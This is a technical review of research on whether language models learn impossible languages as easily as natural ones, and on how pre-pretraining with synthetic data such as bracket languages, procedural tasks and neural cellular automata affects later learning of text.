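Kallini and colleagues suspect that the relevant bias is towards information locality, which means that tokens that help predict each other tend to be close together. Shuffling a whole sentence scatters such tokens, shuffling groups of three moves them only slightly, and reversal keeps neighbours together. In their results, the languages that separated these tokens more were harder to learn.

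In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) introduced m-local entropy as a measure of information locality. It is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for a predictor that sees only the previous m − 1 symbols. They tested transformers and LSTMs on languages made by altering natural text and on languages generated by probabilistic finite-state machines. Both architectures did worse on languages with higher m-local entropy, even when the global entropy, which takes the whole context into account, was the same.

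Reversing a text leaves its m-local entropy unchanged, apart from small effects at the ends of sentences, because every sequence of m tokens becomes its mirror image and occurs just as often. If locality determines how hard a language is to learn, reversed English should be about as easy as English. Most of the evidence supports this. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a much larger gap, with GPT-2 small reaching a final loss of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on reversed text, but each figure comes from a single training run, so the result is weak evidence against the other studies.

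*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) tests locality in a fully controlled universe. Its languages are made of three-letter sequences drawn from fixed sets, using only the letters a to f. One set contains `abc` and every sequence made by shifting all three letters equally far along the alphabet, which wraps from f back to a, as in `efa`. Another contains `ace` and `dfb`. The first letter is random and determines the other two.

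A sentence in the control language contains sequences from one set and then from the next, as in `abcefa` followed by `acedfb`. The antilocal version alternates letters from the two parts, giving `aabcceedffab`. Neighbouring letters now come from different sets, so the previous letter doesn't help predict the next one, and the letter that does is two places back. Alternating between k + 1 parts moves it k + 1 places back. Each antilocal sentence reorders the letters of a control sentence, so the global entropy is the same. With one random letter in every three, the loss floor is (log₂ 6)/3, or about 0.86 bits per token.

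McInnerney and colleagues trained GPT-2 on languages with k from 1 to 8, using three seeds for each. Every model came within 1% of the floor, but the models took longer to learn the antilocal languages, and the delay generally grew with k. On these languages the models also spent long periods doing no better than guessing, which never happened on the controls.

In this experiment, locality affected how fast GPT-2 learned but not its final performance. Kallini and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps and Yang and colleagues for 1,200, so some of the gaps they found could be delays that longer training would remove. The comparison is only suggestive, because the antilocal languages are far simpler than English and all their dependencies have the same length. McInnerney and colleagues note that natural text contains many more short dependencies than long ones, so a model also gets less training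 on the long ones. Their antilocal languages also contain crossing dependencies, which the controls lack.

The cause of the bias is unclear, since nothing obvious about attention would make a transformer favour recent tokens. DeBERTa, which uses the text on both sides of a masked token, learned the antilocal languages about as quickly as the controls. The bias may therefore come from predicting in one direction, which people also have to do when they listen. But DeBERTa also handles positions differently from GPT-2, which could explain the result instead.

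### Larger models

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, report that the gap between possible and impossible languages shrinks in larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on four of the altered languages than on their controls:

| Model | One order per sentence length | Marker four words after verb | Partial reversal | Random shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
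| GPT-2 | 58.3% | 32.9% | 9.9% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 36.6% | 13.2% | 6.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 21.8% | 2.2% | 5.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.5% | 2.0% | 4.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 17.0% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, so they can learn any language that preserves the meaning. The random shuffle result fits this account because shuffling doesn't preserve the meaning, but it also fits the simpler explanation that no model can predict a random order.

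The evidence that model size is responsible is weak. Llama and Qwen had already trained on trillions of tokens before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them on the altered text, so they could draw on what they knew about English. The Qwen models all had the same amount of earlier training, and their gap for the shuffle by sentence length hardly changed between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. These experiments show how well a trained model adapts to altered English, but the debate is about what a model learns easily from scratch. To separate the effects of size and earlier training, researchers would have to train large models on impossible languages from the start.

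### What people can learn

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, dispute Bowers and Mitchell's account of the evidence. In the study by Kallini and colleagues, which Futrell and Mahowald co-authored, every altered language was harder than its control, not just two of them. Futrell and Mahowald also reject the inference from the second premise to the conclusion. They argue that a model can be informative about how language is learned even if it isn't limited to possible languages. It may have some biases that match human language, such as information locality, and lack others.

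They add that people may not meet the standard either. Musso and colleagues (2003) found that people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. If accuracy and speed do not separate possible from impossible languages in people, then a model's similar learning curves for the two kinds of language do not show that it learns differently from people.

Defenders of the original argument can answer that the participants learned the two languages in different ways. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that the brain uses different regions for possible and impossible languages. Hunter also accepts that people may learn a simple counting rule in a laboratory, perhaps with mental abilities other than those for language. On this view, the limit applies to how children acquire a language naturally, so people's success in an experiment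 doesn't challenge it.

This answer preserves the first premise but makes the second harder to test with learning curves. If possible and impossible languages differ in the mechanism that people use for them, a test should check whether a model also uses different mechanisms for the two kinds. Kallini and colleagues' copying experiment is the closest existing test, and it found the same mechanism for the natural rule and the counting rules. It covered only one kind of rule, and its control lacked the constituent-based separation that Hunter asks for.

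Raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical, so researchers can't directly test whether children could learn one. Kallini and Potts propose using models as instruments instead. Researchers would start from clear cases of possible and impossible languages, change the models until they distinguish these better, and then use the improved models as evidence about unclear cases. They suggest, for example, weakening a transformer's nearly perfect memory for earlier words, which might strengthen its bias toward local dependencies. A model adjusted in this way could still distinguish the clear cases for reasons unrelated to human learning, so its results on unclear cases would need support from evidence about people.

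## Training on formal languages before natural text

Kallini and Potts suggest altering a transformer's design to change what it learns easily. Researchers can also do this by changing what the model trains on first. In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on synthetic sequences, then keeps its parameters and begins ordinary pretraining on natural text. If a model learns English faster after predicting brackets, something useful must have carried over in the parameters, perhaps a mechanism for linking distant tokens or just a better starting point for training of any kind.

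### Curricula, mixtures and starting points

In curriculum learning, researchers order the training data, usually from easy to hard. El-Naggar and colleagues, for example, presented the shortest sentences first. Hu and colleagues call pre-pretraining a form of curriculum learning, although a string of brackets is not an easier version of an English sentence. They note that earlier curricula inspired by linguistics mostly failed to make language models learn from less data.

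After pre-pretraining on brackets, the model never sees them again and can forget them. If synthetic data is instead mixed into pretraining, the model has to keep predicting it until training ends. Hu and colleagues did not test mixing but say it might work better.

Pre-pretraining also differs from methods that search directly for good initial parameters. In meta-learning, for example, researchers train on many tasks and adjust the initial parameters so that the model can learn a new task in a few steps. Pre-pretraining only lowers the loss on the synthetic sequences, which doesn't measure how good a starting point the parameters are for learning English.

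### From piano music to brackets

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained LSTMs on data other than Spanish, then froze everything except the word vectors and fitted those to Spanish. The frozen part of the network had to combine Spanish words using only what it had learned before. Average perplexity on Spanish was 493 after training on random words, 256 after piano music, 139 after Java code and 85 after English.

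Music and code have many kinds of structure, so the researchers also tried two bracket languages, one nested and one in which pairs could cross. The perplexities were nearly equal, at 171 and 170, which suggests that pairing tokens helped whether or not the pairs were nested. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) also studies music and attributes the transfer to the attention weights. It lists parallels between music and language that could explain the transfer, such as a theme that returns and a verb that agrees with a distant subject, but it does not test this explanation.

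Chiang and Lee (2021), in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, found a similar result with transformers that fill in masked tokens. They fine-tuned the whole model on six English tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. The average score was 61.6 without pretraining. It rose by 14.5 points after pretraining on crossing brackets and by 12.0 after pretraining on nested ones, but fell by 0.2 after pretraining on random tokens.

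In both studies, the same token opened and closed each pair of brackets. Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, objected that dependencies in natural text usually link different words, such as "I" and "am". When they used different tokens for opening and closing, pretraining on nested brackets transferred better than pretraining on crossing ones.

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, also used different tokens but found the opposite. They trained a transformer the size of GPT-2 small on each formal language, then on Wikipedia in English, Japanese or Basque. Crossing brackets led to lower perplexity than nested ones in all three languages. When 1% of the brackets in the nested language broke the nesting, perplexity fell by 5 points on average. Random tokens prepared the model better when a few were very common and most were rare, as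 words are in natural text. Combining these frequencies with brackets gave mixed results.

The two studies may disagree because they placed crossing brackets differently. Ri and Tsuruoka arranged them at random within a sentence, so the distance between matching brackets contained little information. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky gave crossing and nested pairs the same distribution of distances, so a model could learn roughly when a bracket was due to close. Another possible explanation is that Ri and Tsuruoka froze the network after the first phase, while Papadimitriou and Jurafsky kept training all of it. Neither study separates the effects of these two differences.

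### Hierarchical and learnable

Hu and colleagues proposed that a formal language must be hierarchical, like natural text, to prepare a model well for it. The language must also be definable in C-RASP, a restricted logic whose programs a transformer can always carry out, because they reasoned that a mechanism is more likely to transfer if the model has learned it robustly.

They tested the four languages described earlier. By their account, 1-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck meet both conditions, k-Dyck meets only the first, and the copy language meets neither. Every language except 1-Dyck had 128 different tokens. After the first phase, they trained Pythia models with 160 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text, for 10,000 steps, or about 665 million tokens.

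They also trained models with no first phase, and others that began with random binary strings, random integers or C4 text held out from the main training set. The random strings test whether a first phase helps regardless of its content. The held-out text tests whether training on brackets helps more than training on the same amount of extra natural text.

### Grammar, retrieval and exchange rates

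Besides the loss on C4, Hu and colleagues measured performance on BLiMP and verbatim retrieval. BLiMP consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. For example, "Only Bill would ever complain" is grammatical, but "Even Bill would ever complain" is not. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

A verbatim retrieval test uses a short story that contains the same list of words twice. For example, Mary writes down "window, door, roof", has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. The first list is unpredictable, but a model that retrieves it from the context can predict the second almost perfectly, so a low loss on the second list indicates good retrieval.

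To compare the value of formal and natural data, they used the marginal rate of substitution, a term from economics. It is the number of steps on natural text that one step on the formal language replaces. They illustrate it with invented numbers. Suppose that a model trained only on natural text reaches a certain loss after 10,000 steps, and a model that starts with 500 formal steps reaches the same loss after 6,000 natural ones. The formal steps replaced 4,000 natural steps, so the rate is

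(10,000 − 6,000) / 500 = 8.

The second model took 6,500 steps in total, a saving of 35%. With a rate of exactly 1, pre-pretraining would save nothing.

### Results at 160 million parameters

Hu and colleagues tried four lengths of pre-pretraining, from 500 to 4,000 steps. The best length was 500 steps for k-Shuffle Dyck and about 1,000 for k-Dyck, while the copy language did not lower the C4 loss at any length. For the languages that helped, the final loss fell and then rose as pre-pretraining got longer. However, the learning rate increased gradually over the first 1,000 steps, so the 500-step runs reached only half the full rate and differed from the longer runs in learning rate as well as length.

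The table shows each formal language at its best length and the other data at 500 steps:

| First phase | Loss on C4 | BLiMP | Retrieval loss | Rate of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 71.8% | 3.297 | 7.15 |
| k-Dyck | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.338 | 3.57 |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 71.7% | 3.373 | 3.01 |
| Copy language | 3.792 | 71.4% | 3.341 | −0.25 |
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% | 3.393 | – |
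| Held-out C4 text | 3.754 | 71.0% | 3.354 | 6.65 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2% | 3.409 | −5.97 |
| Random binary strings | 3.810 | 71.2% | 3.416 | −6.60 |

k-Shuffle Dyck reduced the C4 loss by 0.039, which lowers perplexity by about 4%. The gain was small but widespread, with a lower loss on 99.8% of the test documents. Random strings made the loss worse, so the content of the first phase matters.

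The evidence on grammar is weaker. Hu and colleagues emphasise that all four formal languages raised the BLiMP score and held-out text did not. But the largest gain was 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point uncertainty reported for models with no first phase. Even random strings raised the score slightly.

The gains on each kind of grammar are also not what one would expect if the models had learned about long dependencies. With k-Shuffle Dyck, accuracy rose most on words like "ever", from 51.7% to 58.3%, and rose by 4.2 points on irregular word forms such as "broke" and "broken". It fell by 1.6 points on sentences, such as questions, that link a word like "who" to a distant gap.

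Retrieval improved more clearly. Even the copy language helped with retrieval, although it made the overall loss worse. The models were still poor at retrieval. If the score covers only the repeated list, a loss of 3.3 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 4%.

### What the rate of substitution measures

k-Shuffle Dyck has twice the rate of k-Dyck, but the two languages replaced the same amount of natural text. Multiplying each rate by the length of the first phase gives about 3,575 steps for k-Shuffle Dyck and 3,570 for k-Dyck. k-Shuffle Dyck simply needed half as much pre-pretraining.

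The rate of 6.65 for held-out C4 text is harder to explain, because one step on natural text should replace about one other step on natural text. Hu and colleagues note that this baseline differs from training for longer because the learning rate starts low and rises in each of the two phases. Much of the benefit may therefore come from splitting training into two phases, provided that the first contains useful data. The advantage of brackets over the same amount of natural text is much smaller than a rate of 7.15 suggests. Brackets give a loss of 3.741 and natural text gives 3.754, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.015 on each. Hu and colleagues also chose the best of four lengths for the formal languages, but used a fixed length for the held-out text.

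The rate can be large even when the improvement in loss is small, because loss falls so slowly late in training that even a slight reduction takes many steps.

### The run with one billion parameters

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of C4. After about 30 million tokens of k-Shuffle Dyck, the model needed only 1.10 billion tokens in total to match the final loss of the model without pre-pretraining. They report a saving of 33% and a rate of substitution of 17.3. k-Shuffle Dyck also did better than held-out text on all three measures.

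The result shows that the benefit is not limited to very small models. But this model saw fewer than two tokens per parameter, so a fully trained model might not save a third of its data. The saving could shrink with longer training if pre-pretraining mainly speeds up the early stages. Hu and colleagues say the benefit beyond this scale is unknown. Later studies have tested longer training and other synthetic tasks.

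### Structure or local statistics

k-Shuffle Dyck also has simple local patterns, such as some tokens being more likely to follow others. To find out whether these explain the benefit, Hu and colleagues counted single tokens, pairs and triples in the bracket data and generated new training sets from each set of counts. These sets kept the local statistics but lost the rule that every bracket must close.

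All three sets were less useful than the real brackets. The set generated from triples was the most useful, followed by pairs and then single tokens, so local statistics may account for part of the benefit. The comparison rules out only patterns of up to three tokens as the full explanation.

In a separate test, Hu and colleagues varied the number of bracket types from 32 to 256. The best number was 128, but the main experiments used 64, so the main results probably understate how effective k-Shuffle Dyck can be.

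### Do the same attention heads do the work?

Hu and colleagues suspected that the model reuses attention heads it developed for brackets when it learns natural text. They tested this in three steps:

1. After pre-pretraining on k-Shuffle Dyck, a pruning algorithm selected about half of the attention heads, keeping those that mattered most for predicting brackets.
2. They put all the heads back and trained the whole model on C4.
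3. They then disabled half the heads in the trained model by replacing each one's output with its average, so that it no longer responded to the text.

| Heads left active after training on C4 | Loss on C4 | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| The half selected on brackets | 4.23 | 69.1% |
| A random half | 4.76 | 65.2% |
| The half not selected | 5.9 | 58.3% |

The heads that mattered for brackets therefore also mattered for English. They were not enough on their own, since the loss with only these heads was 4.23, well above the complete model's 3.74. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement also fell by 12 points, the largest drop in any BLiMP category. This fits poorly with the idea that these heads handle grammatical dependencies. Hu and colleagues argue that the sentences in the categories where accuracy fell most are short and mainly test word forms, which brackets could not have taught. But an earlier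 version of the paper reports that pre-pretraining improved accuracy on word forms too, so not all of its benefit depends on the selected heads.

A head can remain important while its function changes. To show that a head matches words in English the way it matched brackets, researchers would have to compare what it attends to before and after training on C4. The experiment also doesn't show that reuse causes the benefit, because some heads may become important early in training on any structured data and stay important. Applying the same test after pre-pretraining on the copy language, which did not lower the C4 loss, would help settle this. If the heads selected for copying also remained important, reuse alone could not explain why brackets help.

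### Testing the two conditions

The evidence for the first condition is fairly strong if "hierarchical" is read loosely. All three bracket languages lowered the loss, and the copy language did not. But pairs can cross freely in k-Shuffle Dyck, the best of the four, and Papadimitriou and Jurafsky describe their own crossing language as non-recursive. The results therefore support a weaker condition, that tokens should have partners at varying distances, without showing that phrases have to nest inside one another.

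The copy language also fails both conditions, so we can't tell from its poor result which one matters. Random strings are a partial control. They did harm even though a C-RASP program can define the set of all strings by accepting everything, so being definable in C-RASP is not enough. A better control would be a language in C-RASP with clear structure but no hierarchy.

The second condition has less support. k-Dyck is not in C-RASP but almost matched k-Shuffle Dyck on C4 and BLiMP. It was clearly worse only at retrieval, and it needed 500 more steps of pre-pretraining. 1-Dyck is in C-RASP but had a higher loss than k-Dyck, perhaps because it has only two tokens. The published abstract claims only "modest support" for this condition.

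The experiment may not have properly tested the second condition. k-Dyck is outside C-RASP only because its brackets can nest to any depth. Hu and colleagues' generator for k-Shuffle Dyck forces a bracket to close whenever 16 are open, and the experiment matched depths across the three bracket languages. If k-Dyck had the same limit, a program could keep a separate count for each type of bracket at each of the 16 depths and reject a string if any count fell below zero. In `([)]`, for example, the `)` closes a bracket at depth 2, where no round bracket is open. Each condition in such a program refers to only one position, so C-RASP allows it. The k-Dyck strings in the experiment may therefore have met the second condition, which would explain why they worked almost as well as k-Shuffle Dyck. A fairer test would compare languages that still differ on this condition at the depths and lengths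 the model sees in training.

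## What formal-language training transfers

Hu and colleagues found that a short phase on brackets helps a model learn English, and they credit structure that brackets share with grammar. Other researchers have since found similar gains from data with no grammar at all, such as lists with their duplicates removed. There are at least four explanations:

| Explanation | What the model gains | What should follow |
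|---|---|---|
| Grammatical prior | An expectation of hierarchical structure | Higher BLiMP scores, mainly after hierarchical data |
| Long-range retrieval | A way to find and reuse earlier tokens | Better verbatim retrieval, after any data that requires looking back |
| Algorithmic skills | Separate skills such as copying or sorting | Different data help with different tasks, including code and maths |
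| Better-scaled weights | Starting weights of a more useful size | The gain survives when the weights in each layer change places |

These explanations can overlap. Retrieving an earlier token is an algorithmic skill, and it could also help a model make a verb agree with a distant subject.

### Shuffled weights and partial transfer

Transformers are sensitive to the size of their starting weights, so any first phase of training might help merely by changing that size. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this on small transformers, most with two layers and vectors of 16 numbers. They trained each model on procedural data (the output of a simple explicit algorithm), then fine-tuned it on a task that tests one skill. In the Haystack task, the model reads a list of markers, each followed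 by a value, then sees one marker again and has to give its value, which is the operation an induction head performs.

Shuffling the weights within each layer before fine-tuning, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, badly hurt performance on Haystack and addition. Sorting and language modelling kept part of the gain from pretraining, so better-scaled weights may explain some of the benefit for natural text. Adding random noise to the weights reduced the gain on every task, so their exact values matter too.

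The researchers then transferred only parts of each model. After training on plain copying, a model that kept all its weights scored 18.8% on Haystack, while one that kept only its attention weights, with everything else random, scored 99.0%. The copying phase had taught the attention layers something useful but left the other layers in a state that interfered. For adding numbers with their digits reversed, however, transferring only the attention weights was the worst choice.

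One combined model used the attention layers from a model trained on Set, a task that removes duplicates so that `1 2 2` becomes `1 2`, and the feed-forward layers from a model trained on a cellular automaton. It scored between 80% and 99% on four tasks, while each source model did poorly on at least one of them.

### Procedural data before text, code and maths

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to ten kinds of procedural data and to larger models. In the small models, training on k-Dyck with four bracket types raised accuracy on Haystack from 11% to 98%. This gain required transferring the whole model, as accuracy stayed near 11% when only the attention weights carried over.

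k-Shuffle Dyck, the best language for natural text in Hu and colleagues' experiments, gave 7% on Haystack with four types of bracket and 19% with sixteen. One possible reason is that only k-Dyck requires the model to find one particular earlier bracket. Whatever the reason, a language can help with English without teaching a small model to retrieve.

Training on the procedural tasks also made models worse at some other tasks. Training on the Set task raised sorting accuracy from 83% to 94% but lowered reversed-addition accuracy from 76% to 45%. This is more consistent with the procedural tasks teaching separate skills than with their building a general readiness to learn.

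Jiang and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for these small models. Shuffling the weights removed nearly all the gain on every task except sorting. The useful attention heads put most of their attention on a few tokens, but forcing heads to do this without procedural training did not reproduce the benefit. They did not repeat the weight-shuffling test on natural text, where the 2025 study had found that part of the gain survived.

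Jiang and colleagues trained models of about 124 million parameters on text, code and maths. Starting with as few as 2.1 million procedural tokens, between 0.1% and 0.3% of the main training data, lowered the final loss. Models that began this way matched the baseline with 55% as much C4 text, 67% as much code or 86% as much maths, though the maths result required 10.4 million procedural tokens. The researchers had searched for the procedural tasks, sequence lengths and training times that worked best, which gives their method a slight advantage in the comparison with the baseline.

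The gain persisted in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. After a first phase on Union, which merges two lists without duplicates, its perplexity on C4 was 27.3, compared with 28.8 for the baseline. It could match the baseline with 66% of the text.

The best layers to transfer depended on the target data. Transferring only the attention weights worked best for pure code, while transferring only the feed-forward weights worked best for natural text. Transferring both worked best for code with comments and for maths problems in words. Using only the feed-forward weights reduced the C4 text needed even further, to 42%. The benefit from feed-forward weights is puzzling because researchers usually think of these layers as storing facts, and procedural data contain no facts about the world.

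### Neural cellular automata

A neural cellular automaton is a grid in which a small neural network computes each cell's next state from its neighbours. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 12 by 12 grids with ten possible states per cell. Each sequence had a new network with random weights, so the rule changed between sequences.

Lee and colleagues turned each grid into tokens by cutting it into 36 patches of 2 by 2 cells and giving each of the 10,000 possible patches its own token. A sequence lists the patches of one grid after another, for up to 2,048 tokens. The cells in a patch have neighbours in nine patches of the previous grid, so a model that predicts the patch exactly has to look up nine earlier tokens and infer the rule that combines them. To exclude patterns that were too simple, the researchers removed sequences that gzip,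 a standard compression program, could shrink to half their size or less.

Lee and colleagues pre-pretrained models on 164 million tokens generated by the automata, then trained them on web text, maths or code. In the main results, perplexity fell by 4% to 6%, and the models reached the baseline's final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. Pre-pretraining on the automata led to 5% lower perplexity than pre-pretraining on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text. It also worked better than pre-pretraining on k-Dyck, but Lee and colleagues did not test k-Shuffle Dyck. Gains on reasoning tests were mostly modest. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

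Two further results support the idea that what transfers is a mechanism for inferring rules from context. Resetting the attention weights after the first phase hurt performance most, on both web text and code. Compared with models with random weights, the automaton models also had 22 times as many heads that match earlier tokens, as induction heads do. This comparison is weak evidence because many kinds of training create such heads. A model trained equally long on web text would have been a better baseline.

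Lee and colleagues also found that keeping the feed-forward weights made transfer to web text worse, while Jiang and colleagues found that these weights were the most useful part to keep. The two teams used different synthetic data, and Lee and colleagues reset one part of the model at a time, while Jiang and colleagues kept only one part at a time. Nobody has run both tests on the same models.

The best automata also depended on the target. Web text benefited most from sequences that gzip could shrink only slightly, while code benefited most from more regular ones. Code compresses far better than web text, so Lee and colleagues suggest matching the complexity of the synthetic data to that of the target. There would be less reason to expect such a match if only retrieval mattered.

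### Clearer dependencies and logical derivations

The largest comparison so far is *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, by Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues. They describe two more kinds of synthetic data, each from another team.

Mita and colleagues (2026) objected that k-Shuffle Dyck gives no cue to which opening bracket a closing one belongs. In `([(]))`, for example, two round brackets are open when the first `)` arrives. Their language, MP-Struct Core, places marker tokens beside each pair to make every match unambiguous. It also imitates agreement, as between subject and verb, and displacement, as when "who" moves to the front of a question. They reported better grammar scores and attributed the gain to the reduced ambiguity. It is unclear why the ambiguity matters for prediction, since the two open brackets are identical and a model can predict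 `)` without choosing between them.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained models on formal logical derivations, which apply fixed rules to reach new statements from earlier ones. They claim that this training helps a model acquire skills. Like Lee and colleagues, they replaced the token vectors after the first phase, so any benefit had to come from the rest of the network.

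### From 500 million to 7 billion parameters

Yamaguchi and colleagues asked whether the gains survive in larger models, with more training and more varied data. They trained models for 500 steps on about a billion synthetic tokens, then for 10,000 steps on 21 billion ordinary ones. Four mixtures of ordinary data contained different shares of web text, code and maths. The table shows how much k-Shuffle Dyck changed the average score, in percentage points, on ten benchmarks of reading, science questions, common sense and word prediction:

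| Mixture | Web text | Code | Maths | 500M model | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | +0.3 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| SmolLM3 | 79.8% | 12.0% | 3.0% | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| OLMo3 | 76.9% | 7.1% | 3.4% | +0.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Marin | 92.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% | +1.4 | +2.0 | +1.9 |

The average gain was 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. A first phase on held-out text changed the averages by only −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2, so the extra training steps do not explain the gain.

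The advantage also lasted when Yamaguchi and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models for longer, on up to 100 billion tokens. The bracket models stayed ahead at every measurement. On Marin, the bracket model averaged 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the baseline averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket model therefore needed at least 21 billion fewer ordinary tokens to match the baseline, though it also trained on about 1 billion synthetic ones. On C4 the saving was smaller, since the bracket model at 63 billion tokens was still behind the baseline at 84 billion.

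The 7-billion-parameter model's gain on Marin averaged 0.6 points. Larger models may benefit less, but this one was also trained on fewer tokens per parameter (about 11, compared with 33 for the smaller model). Its largest gain, 1.0 point, came at the end of training.

Almost every figure comes from a single run. The exception is the 3-billion-parameter model on Marin, where three random seeds gave gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The similar gains are reassuring for that combination, but brackets had also helped most on Marin at that size.

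Earlier studies went beyond 1 billion parameters and 2 billion tokens, the limits that Yamaguchi and colleagues report for them. The current version of Lee and colleagues' paper reports a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens, and Jiang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on up to 10.5 billion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues' study adds the 7-billion-parameter model, the realistic mixtures and a direct comparison of synthetic tasks.

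### Web text and the OLMo3 exception

Code and maths contain plenty of nested structure, so a model that trains on them might not need to train on brackets first. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by changing the Marin mixture for their 3-billion-parameter model. The gain from training on brackets first stayed at 2.0 points when they raised the share of maths from 1.3% to 17%. It was 1.5 points with web text alone, 1.0 with only educational web pages, and 0.2 with only code and maths.

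They conclude that the benefit depends on web text. However, all ten benchmarks are in English, so a model trained almost entirely on code and maths has little chance to show progress on them. Jiang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both measured performance on code and maths and found clear gains. The near-zero result may therefore reflect the choice of benchmarks more than what the model learned.

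The weak results on OLMo3 remain unexplained. OLMo3 has the same share of web text as the Marin variant with 17% maths, where brackets still helped just as much. Baseline models trained on OLMo3 hardly improved on several benchmarks between 1 and 3 billion parameters, so something about the mixture or these runs seems to have limited the larger model, with or without brackets.

### Grammar scores and retrieval scores

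Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain stable if its average over the second half of training exceeds its standard deviation across checkpoints, the saved versions of the model. By this measure, k-Shuffle Dyck produced a stable gain in benchmark scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and mixture. The gain was stable in 7 combinations for verbatim retrieval and in only 1 for BLiMP.

That one BLiMP gain, 4.1 points for the 1-billion-parameter model on OLMo3, is weak evidence for a grammatical prior. The baseline score was unusually low there, and training on held-out text raised it by 3.7 points. Training on brackets also lowered the benchmark average in that setting.

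Averaged over all 12 combinations, training on brackets raised BLiMP scores by 0.7 points, close to the gain that Hu and colleagues reported. But training on held-out text raised them by 0.6, so little of the improvement seems specific to brackets. On retrieval, brackets lowered the loss by 0.055, compared with 0.015 for held-out text.

BLiMP scores also fluctuate widely during training. In half the combinations, brackets appeared to help on either the final checkpoint or the average over the second half of training, but not both. In one long run on C4, the bracket model's last BLiMP score was 15.5 points below the baseline's, while its benchmark average was 1.6 points above. Jiang and colleagues reported BLiMP gains of 1.4 and 2.3 points for their larger models, with one score per model, and differences this small could easily be noise. A small grammatical benefit could also go undetected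 because of this noise.

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that pre-pretraining teaches long-range retrieval. They cite the benchmark gains, which were most consistent on tests that depend on earlier text, such as LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage.

However, their retrieval measure does not isolate retrieval. Like Hu and colleagues, they average the loss over the whole story, including the surrounding sentences and the unpredictable first list. A model that predicts English slightly better will therefore improve on this measure even if it is no better at copying the second list. Scoring only the second list would separate copying from general English prediction.

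Retrieval and benchmark scores also did not improve together in several cases. In one of the three seeds on Marin, retrieval got slightly worse although the benchmark gain was the full 1.9 points. On OLMo3, automata produced a stable improvement in retrieval but no benchmark gain.

### Why Set helps in one study and hurts in another

The other main evidence for the retrieval account is a comparison of synthetic tasks. The table shows the change from the baseline for 3-billion-parameter models, averaged over the four mixtures. A negative change in retrieval loss is an improvement.

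| First phase | Benchmark average | BLiMP | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| MP-Struct Core | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Neural cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Set | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Automata have no grammar, but training on them worked about as well as training on brackets, which is evidence against a purely grammatical explanation. MP-Struct Core did no better than k-Shuffle Dyck, so removing ambiguity did not help at this scale. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the three successful tasks all require finding a specific earlier position, while Set only requires a running record of which values have appeared.

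That description of Set is doubtful. Given `3 1 3 2`, the model has to output `3 1 2`. After writing 1, it has to find 1 in the input, skip the repeated 3 and copy the 2. The model can use a record of the values seen so far to decide what to skip, but not to determine what comes next. Shinnick and colleagues also found that attention layers trained on Set raised accuracy on Haystack, a pure retrieval task, from 11% to 89%. By contrast, a model can solve k-Shuffle Dyck by counting.

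Jiang and colleagues found that Set helps with text, code and maths, so the 7.2-point loss needs another explanation. The two experiments differed in almost every detail:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 3 billion |
| Length | Inputs of 8 to 64 values | Input and output together fill 2,048 values |
| Different values | 100 | 999 |
| Tokens that count towards the loss | Output only | Input and output |
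| Set tokens | Up to 20 million | About 1 billion |
| Token vectors | Replaced before text | Kept |

A plausible cause of the harm is that the loss covered the input as well as the output. The input is random and at least as long as the output, so Yamaguchi and colleagues' models spent at least half of the first phase learning to predict random numbers. Hu and colleagues had found that a first phase of random integers does harm, though much less in their experiment.

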